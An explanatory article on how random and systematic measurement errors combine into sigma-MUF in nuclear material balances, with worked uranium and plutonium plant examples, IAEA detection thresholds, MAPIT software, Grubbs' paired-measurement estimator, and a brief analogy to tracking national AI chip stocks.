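# How random and systematic measurement errors combine into the standard deviation of material unaccounted for, in nuclear safeguards and in AI chip balances

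## The material balance and its two kinds of measurement error

Nuclear material accountancy is bookkeeping for uranium, plutonium and thorium. The operator of a nuclear plant records what comes in and what goes out, takes stock at intervals, and compares the stock with the books. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks these accounts as part of its safeguards, the system of inspections and reports it uses to try to detect any diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Books and stock rarely agree exactly, even when nothing has been taken, because most of the entries are measurements and every measurement has some error. Inspectors therefore need to know how large a discrepancy measurement error alone could produce.

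They also need to know how large a discrepancy would matter. The IAEA judges this by the significant quantity, which its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines as the approximate amount of material from which a nuclear explosive might be made, allowing for processing losses. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment. Some critics think these amounts are too large, but the IAEA has kept them. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the plutonium and highly enriched uranium values to about an eighth, which would put plutonium at 1 kg.

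### The balance equation

An account covers one material balance area, a plant or part of a plant where the operator can measure whatever crosses the boundary. It runs over one material balance period, the time between two physical stocktakings. The sum is

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

where MUF stands for material unaccounted for. "Receipts" covers every increase and "shipments" every decrease, including measured waste. A positive MUF is an apparent loss and a negative one an apparent gain.

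In most reactors and fuel stores, the material is in discrete items that inspectors can count. MUF should then be zero, and any other value points to a mistake in the books or a missing item. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Quantifying Late Detection in MC&A for Bulk Processes* defines bulk material, by contrast, as material with no identity as a discrete item, so the operator has to account for it by weight, volume, sampling or analysis. Enrichment plants handle it as a gas, reprocessing plants as a liquid, and fuel fabrication plants largely as a powder.

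Suppose a plant makes fuel from plutonium powder and loses nothing all year. The table uses invented figures. Its first column of numbers shows the true amounts, which nobody can observe, and the second shows the amounts the plant measured.

| Plutonium, kg | True | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 120.0 | 120.5 |
| + Receipts | 800.0 | 802.1 |
| − Shipments | 790.0 | 788.7 |
| − Closing inventory | 130.0 | 130.4 |
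| = MUF | 0.0 | 3.5 |

Each of the four measurements is off by less than half a percent, yet 3.5 kg of plutonium, nearly half a significant quantity, appears to be missing. MUF is a small difference between two large totals, each about 920 kg here, so an error of a few kilograms in either total changes MUF by the same amount.

Besides measurement error, a non-zero MUF can come from powder stuck in the equipment, scrap and waste in forms that are hard to assay, incompetence, diversion or theft (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014, *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*). At the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility in Tokai-mura, Japan, powder clung to the process equipment, and by 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg. The operator could measure the residue in place, but with an overall uncertainty of about 15%, or some 10 kg of the 69 kg. The IAEA therefore could not exclude,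 at 95% confidence, the diversion of a significant quantity, even if all of the missing plutonium was residue. The operator spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing equipment before it announced, in November 1996, that MUF was below 10 kg (Lyman, 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

The IAEA's statistical manual for inspectors (1982) starts with measurement error, because inspectors can use statistics to estimate how much of a MUF it might explain. The manual leaves unmeasured residues, clerical mistakes and theft to a further inquiry, which may be largely non-statistical.

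### Random and systematic error

The standard deviation, written σ, describes the typical size of an error. Its square is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The relative standard deviation, written δ, is σ divided by the quantity being measured. For example, a standard deviation of 50 g on a 10 kg can gives a δ of 0.5%. When errors are independent, their variances add but their standard deviations do not. If two such errors have standard deviations of 3 kg and 4 kg, their sum has a standard deviation of 5 kg, since 9 + 16 = 25.

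When errors are not independent, the sum needs a further term, the covariance, which measures how far two errors move together:

variance of (A + B) = variance of A + variance of B + 2 × covariance

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance

The IAEA manual gives the example of a scale that reads 3 grams high. If an operator weighs two cans on it and adds the readings, the sum is 6 grams too high, but if the operator subtracts one reading from the other, the error cancels. A material balance contains both additions and subtractions, so a shared error can accumulate in some parts of it and cancel in others. For instance, opening and closing inventory enter with opposite signs, so Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* subtracts a covariance term for them when the plant has not recalibrated its instruments in between.

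Safeguards statisticians usually describe a measurement with a multiplicative model. Shoman (2024), in *MAPIT User's Guide*, the handbook to a Sandia software package for simulating material balances, attributes the choice to long use at the IAEA. In words, the model is

observed = true × (1 + r + s)

Here r is the random error and s is the systematic error. Both come from normal distributions with mean zero, with standard deviations δr and δs respectively. Each measurement has its own draw of r, but all measurements made with one calibration share the same draw of s.

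Suppose a can holds exactly 10 kg of powder, and a scale's calibration makes it read 0.2% high. Then s = +0.002, which adds 20 g to every reading. At the first weighing the can sits slightly off centre and r is −0.0005, so the scale shows 10.015 kg. At the second, r is +0.0003 and the scale shows 10.023 kg. After a thousand weighings the average will be very close to 10.020 kg. This average is highly repeatable but 20 g too high, and the operator cannot detect the error from the readings alone. Weighing a standard of known mass would reveal most of the error, but the correction would itself be slightly wrong, leaving a systematic error called the residual bias.

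To measure the plutonium in a can of powder, a plant operator usually weighs the can, takes a small sample, and has a laboratory determine the sample's plutonium concentration. Each of these steps has its own random and systematic errors.

Whether an error counts as random or systematic depends on which measurements are being added together. The IAEA manual gives the example of six uranium pellets, three sent to one laboratory and three to another, with both using the same analytical technique. A flaw in the technique shifts all six results, an error specific to one laboratory shifts three, and a chance error in a single analysis shifts only one. The manual calls the laboratory's error "short-term systematic", but for someone who has only that laboratory's three results, it is simply systematic. The period covered also matters. If a plant recalibrates a scale every month and the twelve calibration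 errors are independent, they partly average out over a year of equal monthly receipts. Their combined effect is smaller by a factor of about 3.5, the square root of twelve, than if a single calibration error had lasted all year.

This matters when a plant adds up many measurements. For example, a plant might receive 100 drums of 10 kg each, 1,000 kg in all, and weigh each drum once.

With a random error of 1%, each drum's weight has a standard deviation of 0.1 kg and a variance of 0.01 kg². The errors are independent, so the variances of the 100 drums add to 1 kg², and the standard deviation of the total is 1 kg, or 0.1%. The percentage is smaller for the total than for a single drum because readings that are too high mostly cancel those that are too low.

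With a shared error of 1%, every drum is wrong by the same fraction in the same direction, so the standard deviation of the total is still 1%, or 10 kg. If both errors are present, the total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 100), or 10.05 kg, so the random part adds only 0.05 kg. Dividing the same 1,000 kg among 10,000 small cans would cut the random part to 0.01% and leave the systematic part at 1%. The IAEA manual notes that systematic error dominates in many safeguards applications for this reason, and that more measurements will not reduce it. A better calibration might reduce it.

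### Sigma-MUF as a yardstick

Sigma-MUF is the standard deviation of MUF due to measurement error alone. An analyst computes it from the amounts in each line of the balance, the random and systematic errors (δr and δs) of each measurement method, and the covariances between lines. The IAEA publishes International Target Values for δr and δs. A MUF of 3.5 kg is hard to interpret without knowing whether sigma-MUF is 1 kg or 10 kg.

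The test starts from the assumption that nothing is missing. MUF then follows a normal distribution around zero, with sigma-MUF as its standard deviation, and exceeds 1.645 sigma by chance in 5% of balances. An inspectorate that accepts a 5% false alarm rate therefore sets its alarm at 1.645 sigma. If someone has removed material, the distribution keeps its width, but its centre moves from zero to the amount removed. A loss of exactly 1.645 sigma sets off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. The alarm detects a loss 95% of the time only if the loss is another 1.645 sigma above the threshold, or 3.29 sigma in total. It detects a loss of two sigma about 64% of the time and a loss of one sigma about 26% of the time.

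If sigma-MUF in the plutonium plant above is 3 kg, the alarm threshold is 4.9 kg, so the apparent loss of 3.5 kg does not trigger an alarm. The smallest loss that the test would detect 95% of the time is 9.9 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. It would detect a loss of 8 kg about 85% of the time. To detect an 8 kg loss 95% of the time, the plant would have to reduce sigma-MUF to 2.4 kg.

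The two percentages behind the 3.29 come from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts that advises the IAEA. Cochran recounts that in 1977 the group proposed detection goals of a 90 to 95% detection probability and a false alarm rate of about 5%, which the agency accepted as provisional guidelines, not requirements. According to Lyman, the IAEA then multiplied 3.29 by a plant's relative measurement uncertainty and by its throughput to find the smallest loss it could expect accountancy to detect. The agency has apparently dropped that figure as a formal standard, but the arithmetic still holds for anyone who chooses the same two rates.

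Practice has since become more cautious about false alarms. The IAEA's 2001 glossary put the usual false alarm probability at 5% or less, while the 2022 edition gives 1% as its example and describes limits of two or three sigma. A stricter threshold makes losses harder to detect. At three sigma, a loss must reach about 4.6 sigma for the test to detect it 95% of the time.

Setting the alarm threshold is partly a matter of judgement. Kuperman and colleagues point out that false alarms interrupt production, and that operators who hear too many may start to ignore them or even switch the system off. Lyman, writing alone nine years earlier, thought more false alarms should be tolerated, because people had accepted them at airports after the attacks of September 2001 and plutonium deserved at least as much caution. But detection can remain poor even with a lower threshold. For a loss equal to one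 sigma-MUF, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the chance of detection from 26% to only 56%. A smaller sigma-MUF improves detection without adding false alarms. It also reduces the scope for what the IAEA calls diversion into MUF, in which a diverter relies on measurement error to hide the removal.

Sigma-MUF is itself an estimate, because it is calculated from estimated error sizes using approximate formulas. If the plant's true sigma-MUF is 4.5 kg rather than 3 kg, the alarm at 4.9 kg goes off by chance in about 14% of balances, or roughly one year in seven with annual stocktaking. After each of these false alarms, the plant has to look for plutonium that isn't missing.

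The plant operator and the state or regional authority use this test to check that the accounts are right, and the IAEA uses it to judge whether legitimate measurement uncertainty can explain a MUF. The IAEA also makes its own measurements, because an operator who wanted to hide a diversion could falsify the entries. In the United States, MUF is called the inventory difference (ID), and sigma-MUF is called the standard error of the inventory difference (SEID).

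The same question arises for AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models. A country's chip balance is its opening stock plus production and imports, minus exports, retirements and closing stock. Chips are discrete items, and Shoman treats counting as the only kind of measurement without error, so with a complete count the balance should close exactly, as in a store of fuel assemblies. No such count exists for the world's chips. Outsiders know the stock mostly from estimates, such as a manufacturer's revenue divided by an assumed price, so the balance has errors like those of a bulk plant. If the assumed price is 10% too low, the production estimate for every quarter is about 11% too high, and adding more quarters does not average the error away.

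## A uranium fuel plant's balance, worked term by term

A uranium fuel plant receives its material in large cylinders, turns it into oxide powder, presses the powder into pellets and ships them. The account has few lines, so the full calculation of sigma-MUF fits on a page. It starts from a stratum, a group of similar items that the operator measures by the same method, such as all the cylinders received in a year.

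### One stratum

Suppose a stratum holds n equal items with a total mass of M, so that each item has a mass of M/n. The random error gives each item a standard deviation of δr × M/n. These errors are independent, so their n variances add:

random variance = n × (δr × M/n)² = M²δr²/n

The systematic error s is the same for every item, so it shifts the total by s × M, whatever the number of items:

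systematic variance = M²δs²

The two errors are independent of each other, which gives

variance of the stratum = M²(δs² + δr²/n)

With M = 1,000 kg, n = 100 and both errors at 1%, this is 101 kg², which matches the earlier result for the hundred drums.

Each δ in this formula already combines the errors of weighing, sampling and analysis. The operator multiplies an item's net weight by its measured concentration, and in a product small relative errors add, so for independent errors

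δ² = δ²(weighing) + δ²(sampling) + δ²(analysis)

The rule applies to the random and the systematic errors separately. If weighing, sampling and analysis each have a random error of 0.05%, the combined δr is 0.087%. If weighing and analysis each have a systematic error of 0.05% and sampling has none, the combined δs is 0.071%.

A single n is enough when the plant weighs, samples and analyses every item once. Many plants take fewer samples than weighings, so the IAEA manual divides each random variance by its own count:

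random variance = M² × (δ²(weighing)/weighings + δ²(sampling)/samples + δ²(analysis)/analyses)

In the manual's example, a plant receives 240,000 kg of uranium as powder in 12,000 containers, grouped into 80 batches. The plant weighs every container, takes five samples from each batch and analyses each sample once, which makes 12,000 weighings, 400 samples and 400 analyses. Weighing has the largest random error, 0.066%, but contributes only 1.4 kg to the standard deviation of the total because the error averages out over so many weighings. Sampling, at 0.053%, contributes 6.4 kg, and analysis, at 0.043%, contributes 5.2 kg. Added in quadrature, the three come to 8.3 kg. The systematic errors are of similar size, 0.044% for the scale and 0.057% for the laboratory, but they contribute 105 kg and 137 kg because repeating the measurements does not reduce them.

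The formulas assume that errors grow in proportion to the amount measured. This is often wrong for scales, since a scale may be 0.4 g off whether it holds a full can or a nearly empty one. The manual's remedy is to multiply the error in grams by the number of weighings instead of multiplying a percentage by the mass. The two methods give the same answer when one scale weighs items of one size, but differ when it weighs heavy items on one side of the material balance and light ones on the other.

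### Adding the strata

If no two strata share an error, the variance of MUF is the sum of their variances. The variances of the strata that the balance subtracts are also added, because squaring removes the minus sign.

Shared errors need the covariance. Suppose one systematic error affects both a stratum of mass A, which the balance adds, and a stratum of mass B, which it subtracts. The covariance of the two errors is A × B × δs², and the balance is a difference, so twice this amount comes off the variance:

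A²δs² + B²δs² − 2ABδs² = (A − B)²δs²

The error therefore acts only on the difference between the two masses. If the balance adds both strata, the sign of the covariance term changes and the error acts on A + B. The same holds for any number of strata, which leads to the general formula:

variance of MUF = Σ M²δr²/n + Σ (net mass)²δs²

The first sum runs over the strata, and the second runs over the sources of systematic error, such as each scale and each laboratory. The net mass for a source is the total mass of all the strata it affects, counting opening inventory and receipts as positive and shipments and closing inventory as negative. Sigma-MUF is the square root of the two sums added together. According to the IAEA manual, the analyst squares random errors before summing them and sums systematic errors before squaring them.

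Systematic errors most often cancel between the opening and closing inventories. If a plant has 20,000 kg of powder at the start of the year and 21,000 kg at the end, and its method reads 0.071% high both times, the first figure is 14.2 kg too high and the second 14.9 kg. Only the 0.7 kg difference enters MUF. The random errors do not cancel, because the operator makes fresh measurements at each stocktaking. If the operator recalibrates in between, the two systematic errors become independent and their variances add.

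Recalibration may replace only part of the systematic error, since a laboratory can have one bias that changes with each calibration and another that persists. The manual therefore calculates the two parts separately. In its example of a plant making mixed uranium and plutonium fuel, the laboratory analyses 1,536 kg of plutonium receipts under three successive calibrations, 512 kg under each. A calibration error of 0.13% adds 1.33 kg² to the variance, a third of the 3.99 kg² it would have added under a single calibration.

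A sealed can that stays in the store all year at its old book value has the same random and systematic errors in both inventories, so it drops out of the calculation. Under the manual's procedure, analysts delete such items before they start. If the operator measures the can again and enters the new value in the books, it stays in the calculation.

### The balance of an illustrative plant

The plant in the next table is invented. Its error sizes follow the IAEA's International Target Values, published figures for what a typical laboratory or inspection should achieve. The operator measures each item or batch once.

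| Stratum | Sign in MUF | Uranium, kg | Items | δr, % | δs, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening powder inventory | + | 20,000 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.071 |
| Receipts in cylinders | + | 100,000 | 50 | 0.087 | 0.071 |
| Pellets shipped | − | 98,000 | 200 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Dirty scrap shipped | − | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | none set |
| Closing powder inventory | − | 21,000 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.071 |

The amounts balance exactly, so any MUF would come from measurement error. For the receipts, 0.087% of 100,000 kg is 87 kg, so the random variance is 87²/50, or 151 kg². The systematic error is 71 kg, so its variance is 71², or 5,041 kg². For the scrap, 10% of 1,000 kg is 100 kg, and dividing the square of that error by the 20 drums gives a variance of 100²/20, or 500 kg². The two powder inventories share a calibration, so their systematic error applies only to the 1,000 kg difference between them and adds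 about 0.5 kg² to the variance.

Suppose that the systematic errors of the receipts, the pellets and the powder are partly shared instead of unrelated, because one laboratory analyses all three and 0.05 percentage points of each δs is a bias of that laboratory. The bias raises or lowers every result by the same fraction, so its effect on the balance depends on the net mass of the three materials. That mass is 100,000 − 98,000 + 20,000 − 21,000, or 1,000 kg, so the bias contributes a standard deviation of only 0.5 kg. This sum excludes the scrap because the operator measures it by another method.

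The rest of each systematic error, mostly from weighing, stays separate. For receipts it is √(0.071² − 0.05²), or about 0.050%, and for pellets it is about 0.053%. The table gives both results.

| Variance, kg² | Random | Systematic, unrelated errors | Systematic, one laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | 151 | 5,041 | 2,541 |
| Pellets | 26 | 5,118 | 2,717 |
| Dirty scrap | 500 | – | – |
| Powder inventories | 37 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
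| Common laboratory bias | – | – | 0.3 |
| Total | 714 | 10,159 | 5,258 |
| Standard deviation, kg | 27 | 101 | 73 |
| **Sigma-MUF, kg, random part included** | | **104** | **77** |

The fall from 104 kg to 77 kg comes almost entirely from the covariance between receipts and pellets, which is 100,000 × 98,000 × 0.0005², or 2,450 kg², and is subtracted twice from the variance. The measurements themselves are no more accurate. If the laboratory reads 0.05% high, the plant's books still overstate receipts by 50 kg, which the supplier may well notice, but they also overstate the pellets by 49 kg, so the two errors nearly cancel in the balance.

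The cancellation depends on the bias being the same for both materials. A laboratory that analyses cylinder samples by one procedure and pellets by another may have a different bias for each, and then the true standard deviation lies between 77 and 104 kg. An analyst who wrongly assumes a common bias will set the alarm threshold too low, and false alarms will occur in about 11% of balances instead of 5%.

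With sigma-MUF at 104 kg, a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects a loss of 343 kg of uranium 95% of the time. At 4% enrichment, this contains about 14 kg of uranium-235, well below the significant quantity of 75 kg. But the systematic part of sigma-MUF grows in proportion to throughput. For a plant of the same design handling about 550 tonnes a year, the detectable loss would be close to one significant quantity, even without counting errors in measuring enrichment.

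### Where better measurement pays

*Essential Statistical Concepts* (Croft and Burr, 2021) calls a table like this, which lists the contributions to a total uncertainty, an uncertainty budget. It notes that a few large contributions usually dominate, and that the budget shows the best places to improve.

Here the systematic errors of receipts and pellets make up 93% of the variance when the errors are unrelated. Halving both would cut sigma-MUF from 104 kg to 57 kg. Halving every random error, or measuring every item four times, would cut it only to 102 kg. If one laboratory handles both flows, its bias already cancels, so improving its calibration gains almost nothing and the money should go to the scales instead.

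The 500 kg² for scrap is optimistic because scrap has no target value for systematic error, so the calculation sets that error to zero. If the method for scrap had a systematic error of 5%, the 1,000 kg of scrap would contribute a further standard deviation of 50 kg, and the first result would rise from 104 kg to 116 kg. In the IAEA manual's uranium plant, 1,200 kg of solid waste, half a percent of the input, accounts for 7% of the variance of MUF because its systematic error is 4.6%. Sigma-MUF for that plant is 212 kg, or about 0.09% of input.

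Sandia National Laboratories' *Exercise 2*, written for users of its software, starts from a model fuel plant in which every random and systematic error is 3%, giving a sigma-MUF of about 600 kg. Reducing the errors to 1% for just two strata, the incoming cylinders and the outgoing fuel pins, lowers sigma-MUF to about 210 kg. Reducing every other error in the plant to 1% as well would lower it by only about 10 kg more, to 200 kg.

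Skipping a measurement can also raise sigma-MUF. In one example in the IAEA manual, its mixed-oxide plant stops analysing the plutonium powder it receives and assumes a standard concentration of 0.875. The random variance of the receipts falls from 0.197 to 0.0002 kg², because an assumed concentration has no random measurement error. But the assumed value is probably too high, by the same fraction for every container, and sigma-MUF rises from 3.3 kg to 4.8 kg of plutonium. Changing the assumed concentration to 0.872, based on past measurements, brings sigma-MUF back to 3.3 kg.

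An additional measurement can also increase sigma-MUF if the operator enters it in the books. Fuel fabrication does not change the enrichment of uranium, so the manual's uranium plant can book the supplier's enrichment values for its receipts and carry most of them through to the pellets. Errors in those values then largely cancel, and sigma-MUF for uranium-235 is 6.0 kg. If the plant instead books its own enrichment measurements for pellets and inventories, the two sides of the balance no longer share the same errors, and sigma-MUF is 11.0 kg. The manual advises making the second measurement as a check and booking it only if it gives evidence that the enrichment has really changed.

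### Sandia's MAPIT software

MAPIT, the Sandia package for simulating material balances, calculates sigma-MUF from a simpler formula. As Shoman derives it, the variance of each flow is

(total for the period)² × (δr² + δs²)

This is the stratum formula with n equal to 1. It is correct when a single measurement gives the whole total, for example when a plant collects a period's output in one tank and measures the tank once. When the total is the sum of many independent measurements, the formula overstates the uncertainty because it treats their random errors as if they all had the same sign and size.

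The table applies both formulas to the illustrative plant with unrelated errors.

| | Random part, kg | Systematic part, kg | Sigma-MUF, kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error divided by n, inventory covariance included | 27 | 101 | 104 |
| Random error divided by n, inventory covariance left out | 27 | 103 | 106 |
| Full random error, inventory covariance left out (MAPIT) | 162 | 103 | 192 |

Scrap contributes the largest share of the increase, a little over a third, because its random variance rises from 500 to 10,000 kg². A user can avoid the problem by entering a smaller random error. The handbook advises reducing the error terms by about 1/n when there are several measurements of a stratum. If the errors are independent, that factor should apply only to the square of the random term, leaving the systematic term unchanged. For the 50 cylinders, the user would enter 0.087%/√50, or 0.012%.

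MAPIT also simulates the measurements, and there it treats random error differently. According to Shoman, the program draws a new random error at every time step but keeps one systematic error for the whole run. The random errors partly average out when the program adds up a long flow, so the simulated MUFs should scatter less than its own sigma-MUF suggests. According to Sandia National Laboratories, a later revision handles discrete items separately from continuous flows and lets users specify a recalibration period, after which the program draws a new systematic error.

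The middle row of the table shows the effect of omitting the inventory covariance. Sandia National Laboratories include this term in their derivation but omit it from their code, which they say makes the result more conservative and closer to how practitioners calculate sigma-MUF. In the illustrative plant the omission adds only 2 kg, because the powder inventories are fairly small and the operator measures them well. It would matter more in the IAEA manual's uranium plant, which holds 11,200 kg of scrap and grinder sludge at both the start and end of the year, measured with a systematic error of about 0.9%. Treating the two stocktakings as independent would raise sigma-MUF there from 212 kg to about 258 kg.

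"Conservative" is accurate only for false alarms. If the operator of the illustrative plant used 192 kg as the standard deviation, the alarm threshold would be 316 kg instead of 172 kg, and false alarms would almost disappear. But the chance of detecting a loss of 343 kg would fall from 95% to about 60%.

MAPIT's formula also treats receipts and shipments as independent, so it has no term for the error they share when the same laboratory measures both. It could not reproduce the lower figure of 77 kg.

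### Flows and inventories in the Pacific Northwest study

The inventories hardly matter in the illustrative plant. *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation* (Reardon, Mullen and Harms, 1981) examined how far this holds when inventories are large. The paper came from Pacific Northwest Laboratory, a US government laboratory, as part of the US programme of technical support to IAEA safeguards.

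The paper's model plants convert uranium hexafluoride, the compound in the cylinders, to oxide and make it into fuel rods. The plants process 200, 400 or 600 tonnes of uranium a year. At each size, the inventory is either 33.7% or 80.6% of a year's throughput and is the same at the start and end of the year. The systematic errors for cylinders are 0.16% in weighing, 0.14% in sampling and 0.14% in analysis. These combine to 0.26%, more than three times the figure for the illustrative plant. For scrap, the systematic error of sampling and analysis is 1.63%. The paper uses errors consistent with the international standard of the time, under which sigma-MUF for such a plant should be about 0.3% of throughput.

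For the 200-tonne plant, their results break down as follows.

| Variance, kg² | Inventory 33.7% | Inventory 80.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinders received | 195,900 | 113,900 |
| Fuel rods shipped, analysis only | 56,600 | 56,600 |
| Scrap in inventory, analysis only | 53,100 | 293,500 |
| Everything else | 49,300 | 89,300 |
| Total | 354,900 | 553,300 |
| **Sigma-MUF, kg** | **596** | **744** |

Random error makes up only about 1% of the total, and the effect of plant size confirms this. Going from 200 to 600 tonnes triples the number of batches, and sigma-MUF with the smaller inventory also triples, from 596 kg to 1,781 kg. If random error had dominated, sigma-MUF would have grown by a factor of only 1.7, the square root of three.

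Reardon and colleagues concluded that flows accounted for most of the variance, and that more than doubling the inventory generally had little effect on the chance of detecting a diversion. With the smaller inventory, the cylinders and the analysis of the rods account for 71% of the variance. Making the inventory 2.4 times as large raises sigma-MUF by only a quarter.

The paper's own breakdown of the variance limits this conclusion. With the larger inventory, scrap contributes 53% of the variance, although it makes up only about 15% of the inventory by weight. The scrap term equals 2 × (mass × 1.63%)², so the calculation treats the systematic errors at the two stocktakings as independent. If the method had kept the same bias all year, the errors in the two equal stocks of scrap would have cancelled, and sigma-MUF would have been about 510 kg instead of 744 kg. The true value probably lies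 between these figures, because the composition of scrap changes and part of the measurement bias is likely to change with it.

The cylinders' contribution changes in the other direction, falling as the inventory grows, because more of their error cancels. The 200-tonne plant receives 138 cylinders a year. With the smaller inventory, 20 cylinders are in the closing stock. The calculation gives them the same systematic error as the receipts, so the error acts on a net 118 cylinders. With the larger inventory, the closing stock contains 48 cylinders and the net number is 90.

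The best measurement to improve also depends on the inventory. Reducing the errors for scrap to 0.5% lowers sigma-MUF from 744 kg to 532 kg in the plant with the larger inventory, but only from 596 kg to 552 kg in the plant with the smaller one.

How much a larger inventory reduces the chance of detecting a loss depends on how well the inspectors can measure the product, because the paper's test also uses their measurements. The loss to be detected was 2,500 kg of uranium at 3% enrichment, containing one significant quantity. When inspectors measured finished fuel assemblies with random and systematic errors of 1%, the chance of detection in the 200-tonne plant was 31.8% with the smaller inventory and 30.2% with the larger. The error in the product measurement was so large that the inventory made little difference. When they measured pellets to 0.1% in the 400-tonne plant, the larger inventory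 reduced the chance of detection from 50.1% to 31.7%. Inventories can therefore become the main obstacle to detection once the flows are measured more accurately.

### When simulation replaces the formula

An analyst can also estimate sigma-MUF by simulation. For the illustrative plant, the program would start from the true amounts, draw one systematic error for each scale and laboratory, and draw a new random error for every cylinder, batch and drum. It would then compute one MUF from the simulated measurements. The standard deviation of the MUFs over many runs estimates sigma-MUF, with a sampling error of about 10% after 50 runs and 0.5% after 20,000.

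For a plant as simple as this one, simulation only reproduces the formula's answer. It becomes useful when the measurements do not fit the formula's categories. *Variance propagation by simulation (VPSim)* (Burr, Coulter and Prommel, 2009) describes this problem in MAWST, a program that some US Department of Energy sites use to propagate variances. MAWST accepts only a limited range of error models, so to include sampling error, for example, users may have to divide one real measurement into two fictitious ones. Burr, Coulter and Prommel wrote VPSim, a simulation program, partly so that analysts could describe the measurements more directly and compare the results of the two methods. Its main drawback was speed. Small and medium-sized problems took a few minutes, but a problem with 10,000 or more measurements in each balance period, and at least 20,000 simulations repeated two or more times,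 could take half an hour or longer.

A second use is for plants that do not run steadily. Many measurement errors are proportional to the amount of material, so sigma-MUF changes when inventories or flows change. Pillay (1989), in *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory course manual, suggests modeling the process on a computer in such cases, with amounts that vary from one balance period to the next. This is most helpful at the planning stage, because once a period has ended the operator can put the measured amounts into the formula.

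The formula can also fail when the lines of the balance depend on each other in more complicated ways. Sandia National Laboratories' *StatsTests*, the technical reference for MAPIT's functions, describes its sigma-MUF equation as suited to most traditional bulk plants, such as enrichment and reprocessing plants, where input and output flows are independent. It warns against using the equation for molten salt reactors, where the fuel is liquid and the inputs, outputs and inventory have more complex statistical relationships.

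An analyst who uses simulation must still decide which measurements share an error. For the illustrative plant, the program will return about 104 kg if receipts and pellets have separate laboratory errors, and about 77 kg if they share one. Running more simulations will make either figure more precise, but will not establish which one describes the plant.

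## How paired operator and inspector measurements reveal the size of the errors

The formula and the simulation both need values for δr and δs. Nobody knows the true amount of uranium in a drum, so the error can't be found by subtracting that amount from a reading. An analyst can add up the known weaknesses of a method, such as the uncertainty of the calibration standard or the thickness of a container wall, but this tends to miss some of the error. For a gamma detector that measures enrichment through the wall of a drum, *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, by Burr, Bonner and colleagues, reports that such calculations give a random error of about 1% or less, while comparisons of actual measurements on drums of uranium oxide gave 2 to 4%. Metrologists call the unexplained part dark uncertainty.

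The IAEA therefore also uses paired data, two independent measurements of the same items, to estimate the error variances of both operators and inspectors when it evaluates material balances, according to *The Analysis of Measurement Errors as Outlined in GUM* (Martin and Krieger, 2014). The International Target Values are also based on such estimates.

### The same drums, measured twice

Inspectors choose a random sample of items from the operator's list and measure each one. The operator's declared value usually comes from chemical analysis, and the inspectors' value often comes from a portable neutron or gamma detector, which is less accurate. Neither side normally measures an item twice.

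*Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) describes inspections that last about a week and take place once or a few times a year. Analysts therefore combine several years of data. They treat each inspection period as a group with its own systematic error, because the operator and inspector may recalibrate before the next one. This error is the "short-term systematic" error in the IAEA manual.

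The following data are invented. At each of three inspections, the inspectors measured four drums of uranium powder, different drums each time.

| Period | Operator, kg | Inspector, kg | Operator − inspector, kg | Mean difference, kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98, 100, 101, 101 | 99, 103, 100, 102 | −1, −3, 1, −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 98, 100, 102, 104 | 93, 100, 97, 102 | 5, 0, 5, 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 98, 98, 100, 100 | 96, 100, 97, 99 | 2, −2, 3, 1 | 1 |

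Each drum holds about 100 kg, so a 1 kg error is about 1%, and the calculation can stay in kilograms. When items differ greatly in size, analysts use relative differences or logarithms.

### Grubbs' estimator

The differences show how far the operator and inspector disagree, but not whose error is larger. In 1948, the statistician Frank Grubbs published a way to separate the two errors.

Within one period, each operator value is the drum's true content plus the operator's systematic error plus a random error. The systematic error moves all four values together, so it does not affect their scatter. The scatter has two causes, real differences between drums and random error, and the same is true of the inspector's values:

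variance of operator's values = variance between drums + operator's random variance

variance of inspector's values = variance between drums + inspector's random variance

The two series share only the true contents. A drum that really holds more uranium tends to raise both values, whereas the two random errors are independent and on average add nothing to the covariance. Therefore

covariance of the two series = variance between drums

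Subtracting the covariance from each side's variance leaves that side's random variance.

In period 1, the operator's values differ from their mean of 100 kg by −2, 0, 1 and 1. The inspector's differ from their mean of 101 kg by −2, 2, −1 and 1. Multiplying each drum's two deviations together gives 4, 0, −1 and 1, which add up to 4. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of drums, gives a covariance of 1.3 kg².

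| kg² | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of operator's values | 2.0 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Variance of inspector's values | 3.3 | 15.3 | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Covariance | 1.3 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Operator's random variance | 0.7 | −1.3 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Inspector's random variance | 2.0 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

The averages correspond to random errors of about 0.5 kg for the operator and 2.1 kg for the inspector. But the operator's variance estimate for period 2 is negative, which is impossible for a real variance. This happens because a covariance estimated from only four pairs can easily be too high. When the final estimate for one side is negative, the IAEA manual's rule is to set it to zero and assign the whole variance of the differences to the other side.

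Grubbs also worked out how uncertain his estimates are. For the inspector's random variance, estimated from n pairs in one period, the formula is

variance of the estimate = [2σI⁴ + σO²σI² + σμ²(σO² + σI²)] / (n − 1)

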